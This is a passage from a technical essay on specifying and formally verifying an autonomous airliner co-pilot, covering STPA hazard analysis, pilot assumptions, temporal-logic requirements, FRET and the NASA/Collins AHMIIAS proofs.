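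Restricted English does not prevent ordinary mistakes either. Another requirement covers a hardware fault in the speed brakes while the software is the pilot monitoring, but it directs the warning to the pilot monitoring, so the software would be warning itself. A third requires the co-pilot to raise an alert whenever the aircraft is over a crowded area and within 1,000 feet of the height of the tallest nearby obstacle. It has no exception for landing, so a normal approach over a city would trigger an alert.

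Many requirements also depend on other definitions. For example, the co-pilot must call for a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away without landing, if any of several conditions holds. One condition is that the approach is not stable. A separate requirement defines an approach as stable when the aircraft is configured for landing, its airspeed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it is sinking at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. This definition is incomplete because it was only an example, but engineers could check the limits it gives against a flight recording. Another condition is that the aircraft's position for touchdown is "Unsafe", a term that still needs a definition.

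### Finding the dangerous commands

Interviews mostly reveal what pilots do when things go well. A specification also needs to cover the dangerous cases, and model checking will not supply the ones it omits. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, summarises work on model-based safety analysis that a team at Iowa State University did for NASA. The team found that if the design model omits a dangerous scenario, engineers cannot trust the analysis to show that the design is safe.

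Alves and colleagues looked for such scenarios with STPA, or Systems Theoretic Process Analysis. Older methods of hazard analysis mostly ask which component might fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works and the combination is dangerous. Analysts proceed as follows:

1. List the accidents to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands in one direction and the feedback in the other.
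3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. For each unsafe command, work out why the controller might have issued it.

The team applied this to lowering the landing gear. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot monitoring lowers it after checking the state of the aircraft, the clearance to land and the instructions of the pilot flying. In the study, the autonomous co-pilot could also send the command. STPA recognises four ways a command can be unsafe. Alves and colleagues trace the causes of the missing command in the first row below, and the other rows are illustrations.

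| How the command is unsafe | Landing gear example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The co-pilot does not command the gear down before touchdown |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It lowers the gear at a speed that could damage it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It lowers the gear so late that the wheels have not locked at touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It cancels the command before the wheels have locked |

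The co-pilot might not command the landing gear down because its developers trained it to do so only when the aircraft mode and several sensor readings met certain conditions. A sensor may have failed, so that those conditions never appear to be met. Perhaps nobody tested the sensor's reliability properly or trained the software to cope without it. Each cause suggests a different requirement. An independent warning could sound whenever the aircraft is low, slow and about to land with its wheels up. Engineers could set a reliability target for the sensor, and developers could add sensor failures to the training data.

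The consequences of approaching with the landing gear up depend heavily on whether the pilots notice. The aircraft may crash or catch fire on landing if they do not, but if they notice, they go around and try again, which takes extra fuel and time.

The pilot can also issue commands that conflict with the co-pilot's. If the pilot moves the gear lever by hand because they suspect a sensor has failed, Alves and colleagues want the co-pilot to question the action or try to understand it instead of sending an opposing command. But they want the co-pilot to override the pilot and fly the aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated or malicious. The lever might move the same way in both cases, so the co-pilot may not be able to distinguish them from that movement alone.

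They regard STPA as the most suitable method for this kind of system but found that it gave too little guidance when two intelligent controllers share a task. It also relies on the analyst's skill, and they describe their own analysis as illustrative rather than exhaustive. An MIT team has since extended the method. According to Neogi and colleagues, the extension searches for unsafe combinations of commands, including gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority. For example, a gap would occur if the pilot and the co-pilot each left the landing gear to the other. The MIT team also examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to involve more complicated collaboration than those in use. Most of the examples came from the team's reading, so they may not be typical.

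### The pilot as part of the specification

Engineers can make a requirement true by changing the software. An assumption is about something outside the software, such as the pilot, and it may be false however well the software works. A proof about the pilot and co-pilot together therefore has the form "if the pilot does *A*, the aircraft stays safe".

The pilot has to confirm the target altitudes from the imagined co-pilot's speech model. A proof that the aircraft never descends to a wrong altitude would therefore have to assume that the pilot answers in time and understands what the screen shows. Interface design can reduce how much the proof has to assume about the pilot.

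| Assumption | What the interface can enforce | What needs trials with pilots |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot answers | No change of altitude without an answer; a set response to silence | How often pilots stay silent, and why |
| The pilot answers in time | A time limit, a reminder and a fallback | Whether the limit suits a tired or busy pilot |
| The pilot understands | The pilot has to say the altitude instead of pressing "OK" | Whether pilots notice a plausible but wrong altitude |

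One sample requirement from Alves and colleagues has the co-pilot repeat a controller's command if the pilot does not act on it "within XX (time)". A programmer can implement the reminder, but finding the right value for XX requires trials with pilots.

A good fallback can remove an assumption from the safety argument. Alves and colleagues describe a co-pilot that, while flying, asks the human to lower the gear. If the indicators do not show the wheels down and locked within a reasonable time, the co-pilot could repeat the request, look for a fault, lower the gear itself, go around or swap roles.

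Suppose that, at 2,000 feet above the ground, the co-pilot asks the pilot to lower the landing gear. It then descends at 700 feet a minute and goes around at 1,000 feet if the wheels have not locked. The descent to 1,000 feet takes about 86 seconds, so if the gear needs 15 seconds to lock, the pilot has about 70 seconds to respond. If the pilot takes longer, the co-pilot goes around and makes a second approach. Without the go-around, safety would depend on every pilot responding in time. Fuel limits the number of attempts, so the co-pilot would eventually need permission to lower the gear itself.

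No such fallback exists for understanding, because the software receives the same confirmation whether the altitude is right or wrong. Trials can estimate how often pilots confirm a wrong altitude, but only roughly. Suppose 60 pilots in a simulator all catch a wrong altitude. If each pilot had a probability *p* of missing it, the chance that all 60 would catch it would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The trial therefore cannot rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that nearly one pilot in twenty would miss it. Pilots in a simulator may also be more alert than pilots in the sixth hour of a night flight.

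Airliner safety assessments already contain assumptions like these. Analysts have to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, and Neogi and colleagues write that the relevant specialists know crews do not always react as designers expect. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked committees of SAE International to address such human considerations. As of Neogi and colleagues' May 2025 paper, a subcommittee was drafting reports, and the industry had no well-established document on how to validate the assumptions. Past experience can justify many of them in a traditional cockpit, but there is little experience with a new division of work between pilot and software, so more of the evidence has to come from new studies.

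Neogi and colleagues write that a pilot can be counted on to deal with a failure only if the pilot has enough time, enough awareness of the situation, and skills that have not faded. In the electric vertical-takeoff aircraft they discuss, some failures leave the pilot very little to do. For example, if the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails completely, it is unclear whether any action by the pilot would help.

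Another assumption is that the pilot monitors the co-pilot. Neogi and colleagues note that an often-cited 1951 report found humans to be poor *passive* monitors, which is narrower than finding them poor monitors in general. The design of the task therefore matters, because a pilot who must compare two altitudes and choose one is monitoring more actively than one who waits for something to look odd.

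Researchers at Penn State University simulated monitoring in a drone delivery service with five vehicles and 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a failing battery that would eventually leave it unable to complete a flight. None of the monitoring arrangements they tried detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on which team member had the information and when the check took place. As workload grew, checks happened too late to be useful, and a missed check usually has no visible consequence when nothing is wrong. The people in the study were computer models, so it provides little evidence about how often real pilots miss something, but it suggests that a specification should state when each check happens and what information it uses.

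### What happened when regulators considered removing a pilot

According to EASA, European rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, and of every turbojet. The agency commissioned a study of two ways to relax this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise. In single-pilot operations, which might follow, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. Both would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. The study was to include surveys, workshops and simulator experiments.

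EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as two-pilot operations. It listed five main areas of concern:

- detecting that a pilot is incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking
- cross-checks between pilots
- physiological needs, such as a visit to the toilet.

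Four of these directly affect whether the pilot answers, answers in time and understands. Sleep inertia is a particular problem for the idea that one pilot can rest while the other flies with the software, because a pilot who has just woken may reply promptly and still misunderstand the situation. The co-pilot would also have to take over cross-checking.

EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* used existing cockpits as its reference, so it did not rule out that an autonomous co-pilot could make up the difference. A disclaimer says the detailed findings are the contractors' opinion, but EASA published the main conclusion itself and acted on it. Its rulemaking now concentrates on "smart cockpit" technology, such as monitoring of pilots' alertness, for flights that still have two pilots. Any later reduction in crew would depend on data from those flights.

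EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The study then concluded in June 2025 that more research and new technology were needed, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that pilot unions welcomed the delay. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for AI in particular domains. These would affect cockpit software regardless of the number of pilots.

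National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* describes a US policy of 28 September 2026 that ends permission for one pilot to fly certain business jets designed for two. The FAA estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of other single-pilot Citations certified under the rules for smaller aeroplanes. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison does not measure what a second pilot contributes. The FAA also found incomplete training records and falsified checks, which could account for part of the difference. The case did not involve an autonomous co-pilot, but it shows that a licence is reliable evidence of a pilot's competence only if the pilot was properly examined.

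### Can airmanship be written down?

Airmanship is the general good judgement that people expect of a pilot. Authorities and airlines have already written a lot about it in rules, handbooks, procedures and checklists. Rushby proposes that industry and regulators turn this material into logical rules for safe flight, some for all aircraft and others for a class, such as large jets. It helps that, in Rushby's words, "Checking is much easier than doing". Deciding when to raise the landing gear may take complicated logic, but a rule that it should be up at high speed takes one sentence. Engineers would need only rules that good flights satisfy and every unsafe flight breaks, rather than a full description of good flying.

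The second half of that condition is difficult to meet because the people writing the rules must have thought of every way a flight can become unsafe. Rushby himself warns about the earlier experience with expert systems, programs meant to capture specialists' knowledge as rules.

The main objection concerns emergencies that nobody foresaw. American flight rules allow the pilot in command to deviate from any of them as far as an emergency requires, so decisions rest on the pilot's judgement when the stakes are highest. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them. In more than 45% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents, the crew had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction.

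These figures come only from incidents that ended well, so they cannot measure how often improvisation fails. On Air France flight 447, the autothrottle had locked the thrust, which was part of the recommended response to losing airspeed data. Alves and colleagues note that the pilot flying disabled the lock, and he then stalled the aircraft. Still, the review is good evidence that in many serious cases a co-pilot limited to written procedures would have had none to apply.

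An autonomous co-pilot does not need all of airmanship. Developers can give it a limited set of duties, such as holding a course, reading back clearances and working through particular checklists, and specify those completely. When something unforeseen happens, it keeps the aircraft steady and alerts the pilot, who improvises. A human co-pilot who says "I'll hold it straight and level while you troubleshoot" does much the same. Alves and colleagues expect the most plausible systems to be conservative.

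I find no fault with this reply as long as the pilot is awake, in the seat and following the flight.

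## Writing requirements so that a machine can check them

Giving the co-pilot only a few duties shortens its specification, but the wording of each duty must still define exactly what the software may do. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes an experimental co-pilot that warns the pilot when a position sensor seems unreliable. One of its safety requirements begins "If the operator disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable" and ends "then the active sensor should not change." The operator is the pilot in command, and the active sensor is the one in use.

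The sentence seems clear until a programmer has to implement it.

- How long must the sensor stay the same? It could be for an instant, until the pilot changes their mind, or for the rest of the flight.
- What counts as disagreeing? The pilot might press a button, say "stand by" or say nothing.
- What if the answer comes late? The software may already have switched sensors.
- May the pilot select another sensor by hand after disagreeing?

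A model checker needs each requirement written as a formula that is either true or false for every possible sequence of events, because it can't resolve an ambiguity by asking or guessing sensibly, as a human colleague would.

### Statements about time

Temporal logic provides such formulas. It treats a flight as a trace, which is a sequence of states *s₀*, *s₁*, *s₂* and so on. Each state records the value of every variable at one step. Ordinary logic describes a single state, using "and", "or", "not" and the arrow →, which means "if … then". Temporal operators connect one state to others. Some look forward, such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Past-time logic adds operators that look back:

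| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| previous *p* | *p* was true one step ago |
| once *p* | *p* is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| historically *p* | *p* is true now and was true at every earlier step |
| *p* since *q* | *q* is or was true at some step, and *p* has been true at every step after that one |

More exactly, "*p* since *q*" is true at step *i* if *q* is true at some step *j* ≤ *i* and *p* is true at every step *k* with *j* < *k* ≤ *i*. For quantities, prev(*x*) means the value of *x* one step earlier. Forward-looking and backward-looking formulas can express the same requirements, but software can evaluate a backward-looking one immediately, from what has already happened. This makes past-time logic convenient for monitors that run during flight.

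Suppose that the pilot answers a warning by pressing either "agree" or "disagree", and cannot press both at once. On the narrowest reading, the sensor requirement applies only at the step when the pilot presses "disagree":

always ( *disagree* → *active* = prev(*active*) )

On a more protective reading, the objection stays in force until the pilot agrees:

always ( ((not *agree*) since *disagree*) → *active* = prev(*active*) )

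If "always" came after the arrow in the first formula, the formula would apply only if the pilot disagreed at step 0, and it would then require the sensor to stay frozen for the whole flight.

The following trace satisfies the protective formula. Step 0 has no previous step, so an engineer has to supply a starting value for prev(*active*), here sensor 1.

| Step | Pilot's answer | Active sensor | Objection in force? | Sensor unchanged? | Condition met? |
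|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | None | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Disagree | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | None | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Agree | 2 | No | No | Yes |

The pilot has agreed by the time the sensor changes at step 4. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the formula allows the change.

Now suppose the first three steps are the same, but at step 3 the software switches to sensor 2 while the pilot says nothing. The objection is in force and the sensor has changed, so the condition is false at step 3, and a formula that begins with "always" is false if its condition fails at even one step. The narrow formula is still true for this trace, because the pilot pressed "disagree" only at step 2 and the sensor did not change at that step. A developer who chose the narrow reading could therefore prove that the software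 meets its requirement, even though it can switch sensors a moment after the pilot objects.

A late answer causes trouble under both readings. If the software switches to sensor 2 at step 2 and the pilot presses "disagree" at step 3, both formulas require the sensor at step 3 to be the same as at step 2, so the pilot's objection to the switch forces the software to stay on sensor 2.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid this with a stronger rule for the co-pilot. The active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available. Silence then has the same effect as disagreement, so a faulty sensor stays in use if the pilot never answers. The researchers left missing and late answers to future work.

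Requirements with a time limit, such as "within two seconds", need a metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to these operators. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that linear temporal logic, the kind used above, also cannot express that it is always *possible* to reach some state. It therefore cannot express the requirement that the pilot can always take back control. A trace records only what happened, so it cannot show whether the pilot could have done this at every point. Computation tree logic can express such requirements because it describes all the ways events could branch.

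### Structured English and contracts

Few pilots or avionics engineers write temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, lets them use a restricted English called FRETISH, in which each requirement follows a fixed order:

scope – condition – component – shall – timing – response

The scope might be a mode such as cruise, and engineers can omit fields that they do not need. The protective reading of the sensor requirement would look roughly like this:

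`when pilotDisagrees copilot shall until pilotAgrees satisfy sensorUnchanged`

FRET matches the combination of fields to one of its templates (160 as of 2021) and generates formulas in both past-time and future-time logic. It also draws a diagram showing when the requirement applies and what starts and stops it. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a simulator in FRET for clarifying subtle points of meaning. An engineer could use the simulator to try the two sensor traces and ask a pilot which one the co-pilot should be allowed to produce.

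FRET can also turn requirements into contracts. If *A* is the assumption and *G* the guarantee, a contract usually means

always ( (historically *A*) → *G* )

so the component owes its guarantee for as long as the assumption has held. Here is an invented chain of contracts for replacing a faulty sensor:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detector | At most one sensor has failed | It flags a fault within 0.5 seconds |
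| Display | The detector flags faults | It shows a warning within 0.5 seconds of the flag |
| Pilot | The display shows a warning | The pilot answers within 10 seconds |
| Sensor selection | The pilot answers | It switches within 0.5 seconds if the pilot agrees |

Together, these contracts imply that the co-pilot replaces a faulty sensor within 11.5 seconds if the pilot agrees. Engineers can prove this without looking inside the components, and can then check each piece of software against its own contract. The 10-second figure for the pilot has to come from trials.

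### Checking requirements before the software exists

Once requirements are formulas, engineers can look for faults in the requirements themselves. Consider these two:

1. The co-pilot alerts the pilot within 2 seconds of a fault.
2. The co-pilot gives no alerts below 200 feet.

The second might be there to avoid distracting a pilot who is about to land. In metric temporal logic, they become:

always ( *fault* → eventually within 2 s *alert* )

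always ( *height* < 200 → not *alert* )

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. These two requirements are consistent because a flight without faults satisfies both. But if a fault occurs at 150 feet while the aircraft is descending at 700 feet a minute on an approach, the aircraft will be at about 127 feet two seconds later. It will have been below 200 feet the whole time, so the co-pilot must break one requirement or the other.

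A stricter check, called realizability, finds this conflict. Requirements are realizable if some program could satisfy all of them for every sequence of inputs that the assumptions allow. The program must choose each output using only the inputs it has received so far. No such program exists here, because the inputs can include a fault at 150 feet.

The conflict also affects faults that occur slightly above 200 feet. After a fault at 210 feet, the aircraft passes 200 feet in less than a second. If the co-pilot took the full two seconds allowed by the first requirement, the second requirement would by then forbid the alert.

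Engineers could repair the requirements by letting the most serious alerts through at any height, or by delaying an alert until the aircraft has landed or climbed away. They could also add an assumption that no faults occur below 200 feet. The requirements would then pass the check, but the aircraft would be no safer, because the assumption does not prevent faults.

A requirement can also hold vacuously, meaning that its condition never arises. For example, the sensor requirement is true of a co-pilot that has no "disagree" button. To test for vacuity, engineers can use a model checker to try to prove that the pilot never disagrees. They want this proof to fail, because the counterexample is a trace in which the pilot disagrees and the requirement applies.

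General Electric's ASSERT tool applies several such checks. *Flight Critical Software and Systems Development Using ASSERT*, by Siu, Moitra and colleagues, describes how, when a check fails, the tool returns a small set of the requirements responsible, usually with a counterexample. One check looks for requirements that others already imply. It would flag the original sensor sentence if the specification also contained the rule that the sensor never changes without the pilot's agreement, since that rule covers every case of disagreement. The duplicate causes no harm unless somebody edits one requirement and forgets the other. ASSERT also checks completeness by looking for situations that the requirements leave open.

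*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applied FRET's realizability check to requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The check found conflicts, but it timed out on some groups of requirements, and three errors arose because the requirements did not fully describe the initial state. For requirements with probabilities, FRET removes the probability and checks only the remaining logic, so it could miss a conflict between, for example, a limit on missed warnings and a limit on false ones. Correcting one requirement can create a conflict with another, so engineers have to repeat the check after each change.

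### The Rules of the Air

Pilots already have written rules, so one way to specify an autonomous aircraft is to translate them. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried this with the British Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. They chose three rules and checked them on a model of an uncrewed aircraft's decision-making software:

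- Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first two rules conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. In the first version of the formulas, the rule about left turns applies only if no object is approaching. This gives collision avoidance priority, as a sensible pilot would, but the exception is not in the quoted rule, so somebody had to decide to add it.

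The model satisfied all three formulas. The team then wrote a more elaborate version as a rational agent, a program that chooses actions based on its stored beliefs, goals and plans. When they deliberately removed the priority between avoiding a collision and navigating, so that the aircraft would start to turn right and then turn left, the model checker detected the error.

Webster and colleagues next let the software take account of the other aircraft's intentions. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would then make a collision more likely. The improved software turns left instead, which breaks the written rule. So they replaced the formula with three, covering aircraft that intend to turn right, aircraft that intend to turn left, and aircraft whose intention is unknown. They argue that this agrees with the rules as human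 pilots interpret them. I think they are right, but they based that judgement on their understanding of flying, not on the text of the rules.

The later study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014), increased the number of properties to 23, some of them from interviews about airmanship. It shows how much meaning a rule can lose when it is translated into a formula. Three different rules about avoiding collisions, including one to take "all possible measures", became the same formula, which requires that whenever the software believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula doesn't specify a right turn or a deadline.

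Webster and colleagues defend the formula by assuming that sensors report correctly and that a separate planner calculates a safe route to the right. These assumptions are reasonable for a prototype, but most of the safety depends on them. Similarly, the formal version of the duty to pay attention to air traffic control only requires the software to keep requesting messages from the radio subsystem, so software that requested every message and ignored the contents would satisfy it.

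Checking the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from other objects required a model with actual distances. The team checked an avoidance manoeuvre for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. With the longest range, their first model, in which the aircraft changed heading instantly, gave a closest approach of 1,129 feet, compared with 820 feet in a flight simulator. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's closest approach to 929 feet, and the rule still held. But the intruder always came from the same direction, and the team warn that a more detailed model can cover fewer situations. For example, if no aircraft in the model ever approaches head-on, a requirement about head-on encounters holds vacuously.

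The software should eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that it does not keep an old figure alongside a new one. No rulebook for pilots would contain this property, but the checker's most useful discovery was that the software violated it after planning its taxi route, and so could have approved a flight without enough fuel. Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. After the correction, checking the property took about two hours.

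### Fourteen sentences about an engine

In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues worked with 14 requirements written in English and 20 test cases for software that controls an airliner's engine. Their industrial partner, United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, supplied both. The first requirement was that, under sensor faults and while tracking pilot commands, the controller shall satisfy its control objectives, "e.g." for settling time, overshoot and steady-state error.

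The first translation into FRETISH kept these phrases almost unchanged, as variables that were either true or false. This made it obvious that nobody had defined them. The two groups then held hour-long meetings every month for ten months, with extra ones as needed. They settled the following points:

| Original wording | What it meant |
|---|---|
| "Sensor faults" | A reading is missing or too far from its nominal value |
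| "Tracking pilot commands" | The pilot has commanded a new thrust and the engine is moving to it |
| "Control objectives" | The three examples after "e.g.", and no others |
| Nothing | The requirement starts when a measured value is far enough from its reference value, and stops when the two are close again |

This added 28 more detailed requirements to the original 14. Farrell and colleagues write that much of the detail came from the discussions rather than existing documents, and that they had at first misunderstood some of the text. The partner said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning behind the natural-language requirements".

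The translation could introduce errors. The first 14 FRETISH requirements specified no timing, so FRET applied its default, "eventually". A controller could therefore let the engine exceed its limits for an hour and still comply, as long as it respected them later. The detailed requirements used "until" instead.

One of these requirements has a less visible problem. As printed, its condition is that a reading is too high, or too low, or missing *and* the pilot has commanded a new thrust. Because "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", the pilot's command would matter only when the reading is missing. Farrell and colleagues also point out that the requirement uses the old value of the observed thrust in its condition and the new value in its response. A tool that evaluated both at the same instant would require the thrust to have two values at once. The partner had reviewed these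 requirements for errors, so readable notation evidently does not guarantee that reviewers will notice every problem.

### Translation by language models

Large language models can write temporal logic, so they might do some of this work. Researchers have tried several ways to make them more reliable. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) breaks down a requirement's meaning in stages before translating it, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small models with symbolic reasoning.

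The error rates from such experiments need careful reading, partly because the test sets can be small. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) concentrates on cheaper models, including some that a company can run on its own computers to keep its requirements confidential. It tests several models on 15 requirements, for which the researchers first wrote reference formulas by hand. Even if a model translated all 15 correctly, its error rate could still be as high as about 18%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would write wrong formulas for about 50 of the 281 properties of Miller and colleagues' flight guidance system.

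Wrong translations are also hard to identify. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) first checks each formula for an exact match with the reference, then uses another language model to judge whether the remaining formulas have the same meaning. The published accuracy counts both kinds of match, so it includes the judge's mistakes. The researchers chose the judge that agreed best with people and did not let it grade its own translations. They consider a formal proof of equivalence unsuitable because a correct translation may use different names from the reference.

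A more basic problem is that the reference formula fixes one reading of an ambiguous requirement. If the reference for the sensor requirement were the protective formula, a model that produced the narrow one would lose a point, although the English allows both. If the reference and the model's output were both the narrow formula, the score would be perfect, but the co-pilot could still ignore the pilot's objection one step later. For a safety requirement, a more useful output would be both formulas and a trace that distinguishes them, so that the engineer can say which one was meant.

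### Notation or intent

Kristin Yvonne Rozier, a computer scientist, has called specification the biggest bottleneck in formal methods and autonomy. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) agrees that it has long been a bottleneck. According to figures that Siu and colleagues cite, up to 35% of software faults originate in the requirements, but developers find only 1% of faults at that stage.

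The objection is that the problem lies in people's intentions, not in the notation. Formulas can be quick to write when the meaning is clear. Miller and colleagues needed only a few minutes for most of theirs. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) reports that a set of standard patterns covered 90% of the requirements for a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. But in the engine study, 14 sentences took ten months of meetings, mostly because the two groups had to work out what the sentences meant.

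I find the objection largely convincing, although Rozier's claim still holds if "specification" includes finding out what people want. Notation does sometimes cause problems, though. Sogokon and colleagues note that practitioners find formal logic counter-intuitive, and the unintended "eventually" in the engine requirements came from the notation, since the English contained no such word.

Better translation tools would therefore save time on the easier part of the work. Engineers would still need the formulas, because trying to write them often reveals open questions. A language model could probably write both versions of the sensor requirement in seconds, but people who know how the cockpit works should decide whether a pilot's objection lasts for one step or until the pilot withdraws it.

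## A co-pilot checked against its requirements: the NASA and Collins Aerospace study

The requirement about the pilot's objection comes from AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems), a NASA-funded project that built a small experimental co-pilot and tried to prove that it met its requirements. The project ran from February 2021 to March 2023, according to Neogi and colleagues. The avionics company Collins Aerospace led it, with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology as partners. The fullest account of the proofs, by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, describes a co-pilot with no learned component and includes several of the formulas, so readers can work out what the proofs cover.

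The project was based on a hypothetical passenger service between the countryside and a city centre. A qualified airline pilot would be aboard the aircraft, an AW609 tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane.

### Two scenarios and a program of rules

The researchers derived the co-pilot's requirements from two scenarios.

- **Unreliable sensor.** The aircraft estimates its position with GPS, with lidar (which measures distances by laser) and with an inertial unit (which adds up accelerations and turns). Tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The co-pilot notices that the GPS position differs from the other two, works out the position without it and tells the pilot, who accepts or rejects this assessment.
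- **Aborted landing.** A damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot sees it and calls off the landing, which brings up a rerouting checklist. The co-pilot reminds the pilot about the GPS fault, calculates routes to other landing sites and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives and picks one.

The software co-pilot detects the problem first in the sensor scenario, while the pilot does in the landing scenario. Their dialogue follows rules from crew resource management. The co-pilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge its reports, and the pilot makes the final decision.

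The team wrote the co-pilot in Soar, a cognitive architecture. Cognitive architectures are frameworks for programs that choose actions in a way loosely modelled on human thought. A Soar program consists of if–then rules, which in this case fell into seven groups, including error detection, landing and aborted landing. A separate Java program calculated the differences between the sensors' readings, looked for routes over less populated areas and found nearby airports. Both programs ran with the flight simulator X-Plane, and a test screen let the researchers add an error to the GPS position.

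### The pilot and co-pilot as a pair of contracts

The researchers modeled the team in AADL, a standard language for describing the components of embedded systems and how they connect. The model includes the pilot, the co-pilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Weight on the wheels means the landing is over and the pilot can no longer abort it.

They then gave the pilot and the co-pilot contracts, using a tool called AGREE. The pilot's contract for sensor 1 amounts to this:

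always ( previous (not *reliable*) ↔ (*agree* or *disagree*) )

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the pilot must answer exactly one step after the co-pilot reports the sensor unreliable, and at no other time. If the co-pilot reports the sensor unreliable for 50 steps, the pilot must answer 50 times. An interface could supply the repeats by holding the pilot's last answer, but the pilot must still give the first one promptly. The contract also does not allow for a pilot who notices and reports a bad GPS position before the software does.

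The co-pilot's contract precisely defines the rule about the pilot's consent. If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the sensor the co-pilot recommended one step earlier becomes active. Otherwise, or if the co-pilot recommended no sensor, the active sensor stays the same.

A sensor counts as reliable if its position reading is close enough to that of at least one other sensor, both horizontally and vertically. The limits depend on the aircraft's height above the ground.

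From these contracts, AGREE proved nine properties of the team. One is that the pilot answers alerts, which simply repeats the pilot's contract. Three state that sensor 1, 2 or 3 is never the only reliable one. The others are:

- The co-pilot recommends the active sensor unless that sensor becomes unreliable.
- If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the co-pilot has recommended another, the recommended sensor becomes active.
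- If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor does not change.
- An unreliable sensor is active only if the pilot disagreed with the assessment, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.
- The active sensor is one of those on board.

The property about an unreliable active sensor is the most interesting, because it needs both contracts. Suppose that sensor 1 is active and unreliable, that it was already unreliable one step ago, and that a reliable sensor was available then. The pilot must have disagreed, for the following reasons:

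1. The pilot's contract requires an answer now, so the pilot either agrees or disagrees.
2. If sensor 1 was already active and the pilot agrees, the co-pilot changes to the recommended sensor. The co-pilot recommends only reliable sensors, so this cannot be sensor 1, which contradicts the assumption that sensor 1 is active.
3. If another sensor was active, the co-pilot could have changed to sensor 1 only by recommending it, and it does not recommend unreliable sensors.

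The argument uses only the contracts. Loonwerks' *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)* describes this as the tool's general method, which proves properties of one layer of a design from the contracts of the components below it.

But the result only shows that the team has the nine properties if the pilot and the co-pilot each keep their own contract. The researchers had to assume that the pilot would, and trials have to support that assumption. The co-pilot is a program, so they could try to prove that it keeps its contract, but they first needed the program in a form that a model checker could search.

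### Translating a Soar rule

The researchers wrote a translator from Soar to the input language of nuXmv, a model checker that can handle whole and real numbers as well as yes-or-no variables. One rule in the paper proposes the operator "takeoff" if the co-pilot is in its take-off state, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. An operator in Soar is an action the program might take. Soar collects the proposals, selects one and applies it.

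| Part of the Soar rule | What the translator writes |
|---|---|
| The current state is named "takeoff" | `state_name = takeoff` |
| The flight mode is vertical | `state_flight-mode = vertical` |
| The throttle reading is below 0.9 | `state_io_throttle < 0.9` |
| Propose the operator "takeoff" | The next value of `state_operator_name` is `takeoff` |
| Nothing | If no condition fits, `state_operator_name` keeps its value |

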